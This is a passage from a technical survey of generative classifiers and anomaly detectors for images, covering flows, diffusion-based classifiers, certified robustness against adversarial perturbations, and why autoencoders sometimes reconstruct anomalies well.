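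The result on unrecognisable images has held up better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from noise and optimised images until two classifiers confidently gave different answers, such as a 7 and a 3. When both were ordinary networks, the images were usually unrecognisable to people. When one was ABS, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched ABS's answer.

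Golan and colleagues then showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Of nine classifiers, ABS predicted people's judgements best overall, although it did worse than the ordinary networks on the unaltered digits. No classifier predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did. Golan and colleagues did not design their optimisation to find unrecognisable images that ABS would accept, so a dedicated attack might still find some.

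Nobody has extended these results to photographs with unmodified ABS. In a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues, ABS correctly classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They suggested replacing the VAEs with better generative models such as flows, but class-conditional flows have also had problems on CIFAR-10.

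## What happens when generative classifiers face natural photographs?

Class-conditional flows perform poorly on CIFAR-10 even without an attack. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained the same kind of classifier on digits and on photographs to find out why robustness on MNIST does not carry over. They used a version of Glow that gives each class its own Gaussian in code space. The volume term is the same for every class, so the predicted label is the class whose Gaussian gives the image's code the highest density.

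Trained in the usual way, by maximising likelihood, this model labelled 96.9% of MNIST test digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test photographs.

### Why training barely rewards knowing the class

The cost of encoding an image together with its label has two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

A model that learns nothing about ten equally common classes can give each a probability of 10%, so the second part takes $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits. At 3.47 bits per dimension, the first part takes about 10,700 bits. Perfect knowledge of the classes would therefore shorten the total by only 0.03%, and a slightly better prediction of fur or sky would save more. Giving each class 10% is also the safe choice, because the penalty for a confident wrong label has no upper limit.

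To raise accuracy, Fetaya and colleagues gave the label more weight in training by dividing the image term of the loss by the number of pixel values and leaving the classification term unchanged. In a second design, which they call a split prior, a small part of the latent code encodes the label and the rest can describe the image.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
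|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| More weight on the label | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the better classifiers needed roughly 200 more bits per image, although the label carries at most 3.3 bits. The models also had to encode extra channels of noise, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those for other flows. The conflict was sharper in a PixelCNN++, where giving the label more weight raised accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% but also raised code length from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues also tried priors that tolerate outliers better, training labels that allow for some doubt, and a second network that judges the flow's samples, but none of these helped much.

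The same arithmetic limits what a detector can learn from the label. For the correct class to get a probability of 99.999%, it is enough that its log-density exceeds that of every other class by

$$\log 10+\log\frac{0.99999}{0.00001}\approx 13.8\ \text{nats}$$

(Fetaya and colleagues give this as about 6, the value in base-10 logarithms.) The log-likelihoods of photographs run to thousands of nats and vary between images by far more than 14. When Fetaya and colleagues scored each test image under its correct class and under the most probable wrong one, the gap was too small to mark the wrongly labelled images as outliers.

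This weakens the original case for generative classifiers, which was that a cat image altered to pass as a dog would need a high density under the dog model. In practice, the unaltered cat image already has nearly as high a density under that model as a real dog image does, so the attacker only has to raise the log density by a few nats.

### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can still fool

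Even a highly accurate model may have these problems. *Adversarial Spheres* had shown that a classifier can make mistakes on the data manifold, but not that a density model would fail to detect them. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an example in which a density model fails to detect such mistakes.

Let $U(a,b)$ be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin lies between $a$ and $b$, in $d$ dimensions. Two equally common classes have the densities

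$$p(x\mid 0)=\lambda_1U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta)$$

$$p(x\mid 1)=\lambda_2U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3)$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are tiny. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 in a thick shell further out. The few points inside the ball belong mostly to class 0, because $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$. The model describes class 1 perfectly. For class 0 it makes one mistake, spreading the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius $1+\Delta$.

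In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so this mistake is very small. In 3,072 dimensions, with a shell of thickness $\Delta=0.01$, the unit ball fills only about one part in $1.9\times10^{13}$ of the larger ball. If $\lambda_1$ is one in a million and $\lambda_2$ is one in a billion, the model gives class 0 so little density in the unit ball that it assigns points there to class 1 with 99.995% probability, although 99.9% of them belong to class 0. Yet the KL divergence between the model and the truth is below 0.0001 nats in either direction.

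An attacker takes a correctly classified point from the thin shell and moves it inwards by at most 0.01. Its true class stays the same, but the model now misclassifies it with high confidence. The density also rises by a factor of about 19,000, so a detector that rejects low densities accepts the point. This works for nearly every member of class 0 and therefore for about half of all inputs. The general proof guarantees that such an attack works for more than a third of inputs. It holds however closely the model must match the truth and whatever the size of the change, provided the number of dimensions is high enough.

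The construction would not fool every detector, because almost no normal points lie in the unit ball and a strict upper limit on density would expose the altered ones. Photographs may also have a very different geometry. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of data, and Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the model or the data is at fault.

### Attacks on the label and the detector together

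Fetaya and colleagues rejected any photograph that needed more than 4 bits per dimension and any digit that needed more than 1.4. Every MNIST test digit passed, but only 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test photographs did, so the photograph detector was strict enough to wrongly reject more than a fifth of normal images.

They ran two attacks, first against the classifier alone and then against the classifier and the detector together. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients, so they adapted it by adding a penalty for any altered image that scored above the detector's threshold. The boundary attack uses only the final decision. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping the label wrong. In the adapted version, every rejected image counts as an eleventh class, "non-image", and the search starts from a real image of another class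 because the detector rejects random noise.

The table gives the share of images for which the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector within a set distance. Each range covers the two improved designs.

| Images | Attack | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
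| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

Changes to photographs were limited to a total length of 33/255, or about 0.6 levels out of 255 if spread evenly. The limit for digits was 1.5, or about 14 levels per pixel. So every photograph had a neighbour that was accepted and misclassified, though no person could tell it from the original.

The two attacks gave such different results that neither would have been a fair test alone. On CIFAR-10, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have suggested that the defence stops at least 94% of attacks. The adapted boundary attack's 0% success rate on digits is just as misleading. When the boundary attack ignored the detector, it still fooled both the classifier and the detector on up to 43% of digits, so such images exist and the adapted version failed to find them. Fetaya and colleagues suspect it failed because it has to move from one real image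 to another without ever being rejected, and for digits the region in between has low density.

### Blending two images

To examine that region, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_0$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the first image fades into the second. A half-and-half blend of a frog and a truck shows neither properly, and a useful detector should reject it. The experiment started only from images that the model classified correctly and the detector accepted, and sampled 100 blends between the two images.

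The detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs of digits. The likelihood and the probability of both classes fell between the two digits. For all 1,179 pairs of photographs, the detector accepted every blend, although it rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. On average, the blends were slightly more likely than the photographs they came from, and the predicted class changed smoothly from that of one photograph to that of the other.

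Blending also lowers contrast. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs has about half the pixel variance of the originals, so part of the rise in likelihood is probably due to the tendency of generative models to assign higher likelihood to simple images. Whatever the cause, a detector remains vulnerable, because an attacker can gradually blend an image from any class into one from any other and have every intermediate image accepted.

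The result could be explained by photographs being harder to classify than digits and containing much more that has nothing to do with the class. If you know that an image shows a 7, you can easily guess most of its pixels, but if you know that it shows a cat, you still don't know where the cat is, how it sits or what is behind it.

To separate the two explanations, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were as easy to read as before, and the classifier still got 98% of them right. But the model needed 4.58 bits per dimension to encode the images, compared with 1.10 for plain digits and 3.53 for CIFAR-10. Blends of these images, like blends of photographs, showed no drop in likelihood between the two ends. Blurring the backgrounds reduced the bits per dimension to 3.30 with slight blur and 1.67 with heavy blur.

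The difficulty of classification therefore can't be the main cause. A likelihood-based detector loses sensitivity to the class when most of the image's information is unrelated to it, as in nearly all photographs. Fetaya and colleagues did not repeat the attacks on these images, so the evidence linking accepted blends to successful attacks comes only from CIFAR-10 and plain MNIST, and later work put that link in doubt.

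### Does a much better density model help?

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, replaced the flow with a score-based model, a diffusion model in continuous time. A network learns in which direction to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Following that network along a smooth path turns an image into noise and gives the image's likelihood, as in a continuous flow. Separate models for the ten classes overfitted, so Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single network that takes the label as an extra input. To classify an image, they computed its likelihood once with each of the ten labels.

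The trade-off between likelihood and accuracy disappeared. The classifier got 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images right, almost as many as a comparable ordinary network (95.42%), and needed only 3.11 bits per dimension. It also handled blends of two photographs much better. Averaged over 500 pairs, the likelihood now dropped between the two originals.

PGD nevertheless reduced its accuracy to 0%, both with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value and with changes of total length 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per value if spread evenly. The best adversarially trained classifier of the time kept between 67% and 82% accuracy under the same limits. The test covered only 216 images because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes. However, every attack succeeded, and Zimmermann and colleagues checked their gradients against numerical estimates.

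They concluded that high likelihood for blends cannot be the reason such classifiers are vulnerable. That is right for classification but less clear for detection, because they attacked only the label and set no rejection threshold. An average drop in likelihood also doesn't show how many blends a detector would have caught.

They offer two other explanations for the gap between digits and photographs. One is that the digit classifier's VAE scores depend on Euclidean distance, which is a sensible measure of similarity for digits but not for photographs. The other is that a robust generative classifier needs a small code. The digit classifier described each image with eight numbers, whereas a score-based model's code is as large as the image.

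On CIFAR-10 images with various ordinary corruptions, the classifier was about as accurate as a standard network, averaging 76.2% compared with the network's 74.4%. Noise corruptions favor a model trained to remove noise, and without them the classifier averaged 75.7%, below the standard network's 80.2%.

### Classifying by denoising error

The next generation of diffusion classifiers gave up exact likelihoods. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes a simpler method that works with any diffusion model that accepts a label or a caption. It adds noise to the image, asks the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

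$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_k,k,y)\|^2$$

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) turned this into a defence, the robust diffusion classifier (RDC). Before classifying an image, RDC alters it to raise its likelihood under the diffusion model, which is meant to undo an attacker's changes. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, with an attacker allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, RDC was 75.67% accurate, compared with 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier.

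Even the lower figure is far above the 0% of the score-based classifier. A likely reason is that the denoising error is an average over many noisy copies of the image, and a faint change to the image hardly alters how those copies look. Zimmermann and colleagues instead computed the likelihood along a deterministic path, so a small change in the image could alter the result abruptly. The attacks may also have been weaker, because random scores give noisy gradients.

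### What can be proved

Chen, Dong and colleagues, most of whom had worked on RDC, tried to settle the matter by proof in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024). They showed that the averaging limits how fast the class probabilities can change as the image changes. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain length can make the classifier choose another class. For the plain diffusion classifier, that length averaged only 0.156 and could never exceed 0.39.

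To get stronger guarantees, they used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier votes on thousands of noisy copies of the image. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

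where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding point on a standard Gaussian. With noise of 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, the guaranteed length is 0.58.

The diffusion classifier expects clean images, so it would do badly on these copies. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a likelihood bound for images that already contain noise. In the version that worked best, the model first denoises the noisy copy once, without using a label. It then adds more noise and measures, for each label, how closely the label-guided restoration agrees with the first one. The share of test images with a correct and guaranteed label was:

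| Length of the change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

Clean accuracy was 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 54.4% on ImageNet, though the versions that did best against the largest changes got fewer clean images right. At a length of 0.5, where PGD had fooled the score-based classifier every time, 70.7% of the photographs keep their label under any attack. The vote shares are estimates from 10,000 copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

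Diffusion models can therefore classify photographs robustly, but I don't think this shows that a good density model is robust by itself. The robustness comes from averaging over noise, which also works for ordinary classifiers. The original form of randomized smoothing used an ordinary network and guaranteed correct classification for 61% of CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of length up to 0.25, and for 43% at lengths up to 0.5. The diffusion model is more accurate on noisy images, but it needs about a billion network evaluations for each CIFAR-10 photograph.

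### How far to trust the unproved figures

The guarantees apply to the voting classifier, not to RDC's 75.67%, which was measured using attacks. The RDC paper reports several attacks, but exact gradients were feasible only for a version that takes a single step to raise the likelihood. Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on the full defence. The computation required is an obstacle, since *ADBM* (2024) estimates that RDC needs several hundred times as much as the defence ADBM proposes.

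Results for related defences give reason for caution. Purification also uses a diffusion model, but only to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. According to *ADBM*, a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, from 71.29% to 45.83%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, succeeded less often against purifiers than PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws. The choice of attack can also change how defences compare. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a lead over DiffPure of 1.57 percentage points under an attack that substitutes simpler gradients, and of 37.86 points under averaged PGD.

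*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) did attack the plain diffusion classifier, in a version built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was 89.44% on clean images, 50.17% after a single gradient step and 42.30% under PGD. The paper describes this as outstanding robustness compared with undefended networks, but PGD still more than halved the accuracy.

### The classifiers of 2025 and 2026

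Recent work has concentrated on how much computation generative classifiers need and how they handle unusual images that were not altered to fool them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that generative classifiers depend less on accidental cues and do better when the test images differ from the training images, but describes the computation needed to run them as impractically high.

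Autoregressive models need much less computation than diffusion models. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) used a model that turns an image into tokens, which are entries from a learned codebook, and predicts them from coarse to fine. Their first version classified poorly. They suspected that likelihood training made too little use of the class, a problem Fetaya and colleagues had identified, so they fine-tuned the model to raise an image's likelihood under the correct label and lower it under wrong ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's, with one eighty-ninth of the computation.

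Chen, Inouye and Gao also found a weakness that an attacker might exploit. Adding faint noise to an image's features before the model turned them into tokens changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably shifted the likelihood, though the decoded picture looked almost the same as the original. Averaging over several noisy versions improved accuracy, but they did not find the robustness to unfamiliar images that others had reported for diffusion models.

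Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, blame the fixed order in which most such models predict tokens. They used RandAR, a model that can predict them in any order, and averaged the log-likelihood over 20 random orders. For a mid-sized model, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 67.0% with one order to 76.9%. They then compared their largest model with a diffusion classifier, the fine-tuned coarse-to-fine model, and DINOv2, a leading network that is not generative:

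| Classifier | ImageNet | Drawings and other renditions | Gaussian noise | Photographs chosen to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAR | 81.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 23.3% |
| Diffusion | 77.2% | 40.2% | 50.5% | 15.3% |
| Coarse-to-fine | 71.9% | 25.9% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 34.5% |

A generative classifier can now compete with the best ordinary ones on large photographs, which seemed far off when flows got 57% on CIFAR-10. But none of the columns tests a deliberate attack. The coarse-to-fine model got 5.1% with unoptimised noise, which suggests that it would be easy to attack.

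*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, 2025) tested attacks on small ordinary classifiers that use a diffusion model's internal features, rather than on generative classifiers. The small classifiers took little compute to train and were moderately robust, but less so than adversarially trained networks.

### Does robust classification bring rejection with it?

Tests of how well a model recognises unusual images and tests of how well it rejects them measure almost opposite things. Sudakov and colleagues count it as a success when the classifier labels a drawing of a dog "dog". A novelty detector trained on photographs might succeed by rejecting the same drawing. Someone who needs a system to do both has to decide first which unfamiliar images it should accept.

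A certificate doesn't help with rejection either. The formula for $R$ depends only on the vote shares, so an image doesn't have to be normal to be certified. If a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels nearly all noisy copies of a house number "truck", the method will certify that label without the attacker changing anything. Bayes' rule has already divided out the density, which might have shown that the image was abnormal.

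That density would be unreliable anyway, because diffusion models share the SVHN failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) confirms this for a model trained on CIFAR-10 without labels.

Scoring an image together with its label may help detect outliers that resemble the training data. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, using the label that a classifier predicts, and treats CIFAR-10's trucks as the outliers. Even when the classifier confidently assigned a truck to another class, the estimated likelihood was much lower than for images with confident, correct labels. This evidence comes from a set of example images, and the experiment did not measure a detection rate or test an attack.

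Other detectors apply class densities to the output of an ordinary network instead of to pixels. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) fits one Gaussian per class to features computed from a trained classifier's raw scores. The detector rejects an image if its density under the predicted class is lower than that of 99% of the class's correctly classified training images. It rejected over 98% of house-number images and only about 4% of CIFAR-10 test images, a pair of datasets that flows on pixels completely fail to separate. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses a diffusion model for the same purpose, conditioned on the classifier's predicted label.

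Wang also tested images that PGD had altered by up to 8 levels, and the detector rejected more of them as the changes grew. That attack did not target the rejection rule. An attacker who knew the rule could alter an outlier until the network's output matched that of a clean image, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did when they attacked deep Bayes.

In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) argues that a robust generative classifier must give low likelihood to outliers even after an attacker has altered them, and that existing density models cannot do this. Yin instead trains ten networks, one per CIFAR-10 class. Each learns to distinguish clean images of its class from images of the other classes that an attack has altered to raise that network's score. Yin treats each network's output $d_k(x)$ as an unnormalised log-density and assigns an image to the class with the highest output.

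This amounts to adversarial training against out-of-distribution attacks, which the hybrid training that Pope and colleagues applied to Glow lacked. The classifier got 88.12% of clean images right and 72.27% under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 90.83% and 70.17% for an ordinary adversarially trained network of similar overall capacity. The generative classifier's lead widened as the attacks grew beyond the size used in training. But the outliers in training always came from the other nine classes, so good results against altered images of those classes, such as trucks and frogs, give little assurance about altered images of anything else, such as house numbers.

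## Why do autoencoders reconstruct some anomalies well?

Most of the detectors described so far use a probability density, which cannot be high everywhere. A plain autoencoder has no such limit. Training lowers its reconstruction error on normal data and puts no constraint on its error elsewhere. The detector therefore depends on an assumption, that a network trained to copy only normal data will copy anomalies badly. ("Anomaly" is the usual word for an outlier in this literature.)

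### A straight line breaks the assumption

Suppose normal points in a plane lie near the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1 along it and 0.1 across it. The best linear autoencoder with a one-number code is

$$e(x,y)=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad g(z)=\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt2},\frac{z}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The autoencoder moves every point to the nearest point on the diagonal, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance from the diagonal, $(x-y)^2/2$. A normal point has an average error of 0.01. The detector rejects the point (0.3, −0.3), which is less than half a unit from the centre but has an error of 0.18, and accepts the point (707, 707), which is about a thousand units away but has an error of zero.

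A Gaussian fitted to the same data would put the second point's log-density about 500,000 nats below the peak, because it penalises distance along the line as well as across it. The reconstruction error ignores distance along the line.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this flaw. Let the columns of $V$ be the $d$ perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, each of length 1. With a code of $d$ numbers and data centred on zero, the network reconstructs a row vector $x$ as $xVV^\top$, its projection onto the flat space that those directions span. Any point $a=cV^\top$ already lies in that space, and $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, so

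$$aVV^\top=cV^\top VV^\top=cV^\top=a$$

A point that starts at the edge of the projected data and moves outwards within the space can get arbitrarily far from every training point while its reconstruction error stays at zero. Bias terms only shift the space so that it passes through the mean of the data.

### From lines to real networks

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to these networks only for a simple case in which all normal points lie exactly on a diagonal. A unit that is active for every normal point stays active further out in the same direction, so the network also reconstructs distant points in that direction perfectly.

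For larger networks, the explanation is an intuition rather than a proof. Beyond the edge of the data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the network would behave like a linear one. The encoder and decoder may not match exactly there, so the reconstruction error can grow with distance from the data.

They tested this on artificial two-dimensional data, as a simple case of tabular data, using small autoencoders that compress each point to a single number. With a single cluster of normal points, a ReLU network reproduced some points well outside the cluster better than many points inside it. With two clusters, it also reproduced points in the gap between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, prevented the first problem but not the second.

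For images, they trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Because the code had only two numbers, they could decode a whole grid of codes into images and measure how well the network reproduced each one. One code outside the area used by the training digits produced a shape that resembled none of those digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real 0s and 1s.

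Decoded images have an advantage in this comparison because they lie exactly on the surface of images that the decoder can produce, so the encoder only has to recover the right code. Real digits contain details that a two-number code cannot record. Similarly, in the linear example, points exactly on the line score better than the normal points scattered around it.

Whether the failure appeared depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One such region contained only slanted 1s, which a user would want to accept. Bouman and Heskes conclude that someone with only normal data cannot reliably judge whether a particular network will fail.

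### Natural anomalies made of familiar parts

A random image would almost never lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. Natural anomalies lie close to the surface more often, because they share strokes, edges and plain areas with the training data.

In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), Yoon, Noh and Park trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The AUROC averaged 67.7%, but was only 13.1% when the missing digit was 1 and 53.7% when it was 9. They point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, so a network can assemble the missing digit from parts of the digits it was trained on. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 17.5% on SVHN and 0.6% on plain grey images, but 100% on random noise. Reconstruction error thus has much the same bias towards simple images as likelihood does.

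The problem also occurs outside image data. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets from events with top quarks to flag partly invisible jets, which some theories of dark matter predict. Jets are sprays of particles produced by collisions, and each was represented by eight numbers. Detection improved early in training, then fell to about chance as the reconstruction error on ordinary jets reached its minimum.

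### Is the network just copying everything?

A popular explanation is that the network learns to copy any input to its output. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". As evidence, it reports that a single model trained on many classes of object had a smaller reconstruction error than separate models but detected anomalies much worse. *Learning Unified Reference Representation for Unsupervised Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) gives a similar explanation and proposes feeding learned reference features into the reconstruction to prevent the shortcut.

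Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough code makes the shortcut impossible. In their network, one linear layer turns $D$ features into a code of $d$ numbers, and another turns the code back into $D$ features. If the layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, copying every possible set of features requires

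$$W_1W_2=I_D$$

where $I_D$ is the identity matrix. This amounts to $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, from which they conclude that there is no solution if $d<D/2$. A standard fact about matrices gives a stronger result. The product cannot have a rank above $d$, and the identity has rank $D$, so any code smaller than $D$ rules out copying everything.

Cai and colleagues also argue that the ideal code holds all the information in normal images and no more. They varied the code size on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain scans, with these AUROCs:

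| Numbers in the code | X-rays (RSNA) | X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

A code of four numbers worked best for the X-rays but poorly for one set of brain scans, so the choice of size matters, and the theory does not yet show how to make it. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical detectors, notes that existing methods still find the best size from test results. This requires examples of the anomalies, which the methods were supposed to work without.

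The proof by Cai and colleagues is compatible with the one by Bouman and Heskes. A small code stops a network from copying everything, but the network can still copy some anomalies perfectly. In the linear example, a network with a one-number code cannot reproduce the whole plane, but it can reproduce an infinitely long line. Shrinking the code reduces the number of dimensions in which perfect copying is possible, but the network can still perfectly copy points far from the normal data. Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code for MNIST to rule out the shortcut as the cause. The CMS Collaboration saw no improvement when it reduced its code from six numbers to as few as two. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that networks with small codes still reproduce some abnormal regions.

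### Anomalies in the training data

All of these failures occur with clean training data. In practice, training data often contains a few anomalies, because checking a large collection by hand takes a lot of work. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) trained an autoencoder on MNIST images, with 95% 0s and 5% 2s as the anomalies. At first, the reconstruction error fell much faster on the 0s. After a few hundred passes through the data, the error on the 2s began to fall faster, and eventually the network reproduced both digits equally well.

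One proposed explanation is that the 0s supply most of the early updates. Once the network copies the 0s well, their gradients become small, and the few images with large errors determine the direction of training. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because the network needed more than 4,000 passes to learn the 0s accurately. A smaller network also copies normal images less well, so the user has to raise the threshold and misses more anomalies.

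One remedy removes suspected anomalies during training. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, in which a second network pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. A separate outlier detector flags the 2% of training images with the most unusual codes, and training continues without them. This cycle repeats ten times. A final stage raises the error on the flagged images that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. If 5% of the data are anomalies and the procedure flags 20%, at least three quarters of the flagged images are normal, so the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct rare but normal images poorly.

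Beggel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images accepted. When 2s made up 1% of the training images, the plain autoencoder scored 69% and the adversarial one 91%, or 94% when suspected anomalies were removed. At 0.1%, the scores were 68%, 90% and 91%. The plain autoencoder did no better when contamination was ten times lower, and it did equally badly on digits that were absent from training, so contamination probably explains little of its low score in these runs. Most of the gain came from switching to the adversarial autoencoder, which had a smaller code and an additional test on the codes. Removing suspected anomalies helped more in finding pullovers among T-shirts, where it raised the adversarial autoencoder's score from 70% to 81% at 1% contamination.

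### Stored prototypes and invented anomalies

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, prevent the decoder from seeing the input's own code. Their system, MemAE, learns a set of typical codes $m_1,\dots,m_N$ during training. It compares each new code with all of them, gives the most similar ones the largest weights, sets very small weights to zero, and passes the weighted average to the decoder:

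$$\hat z=\sum_i \hat w_i\,m_i,\qquad \hat w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\hat w_i=1$$

A MemAE trained on 5s, for example, turned a 9 into a 5. With each class in turn as the normal data, the AUROC rose from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. On Ped2, a set of pedestrian surveillance videos, it rose from 91.7% to 94.1%.

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, $\hat z$ cannot lie outside the range of the stored codes. This would fix the linear example, because if the stored codes ran from −3 to 3, the point a thousand units out would have an error of about a million. But an average of two stored codes can still fall in the gap between clusters. Gong and colleagues set small weights to zero because a mixture of many stored codes might still reproduce an anomaly.

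The restriction also makes normal inputs harder to copy. In tests by Cai and colleagues with a 16-number code, MemAE did slightly better than a plain autoencoder on both sets of X-rays. It did worse on both sets of brain scans. On BraTS2021, its AUROC was 63.9%, compared with 82.6% for the plain autoencoder.

In *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) change the training examples instead. In a fifth of the training steps, they alter a normal video clip and train the network to reconstruct the original. One version pastes in a patch from an unrelated photograph, and another skips frames so that people seem to move too fast. On Ped2, the AUROC rose from 92.5% to 94.8% with patches and 96.5% with skipped frames. On the more varied ShanghaiTech videos, it rose from 71.3% to 72.5% and 76.0%, respectively.

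The network learns to undo the alterations its designers thought of. The version trained with patches had trouble with a skateboarder, who looked like a pedestrian but moved differently. The one trained with skipped frames had trouble with someone pushing a stroller at walking pace. *Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) also uses fake anomalies, but trains the network to reproduce them badly rather than correct them. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) learns what noise to add, which leaves less for designers to guess. Bouman and Heskes object that such tests don't measure how much of the gain comes from no longer copying inputs far from the normal data.

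### Measuring distance between codes

The point at (707, 707) has no reconstruction error, but its code is a thousand standard deviations from normal. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore adds a measure of how unusual the code is:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the normal codes. In the linear example, a suitably weighted sum of the reconstruction error and $D_M^2$ gives the same ranking as the Gaussian density.

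Beggel and colleagues tested a similar combination on clean training data, with T-shirts as normal and pullovers as anomalies. Reconstruction error alone gave a balanced accuracy of 72%, the likelihood of the code alone gave 73%, and rejecting images that failed either test gave 80%.

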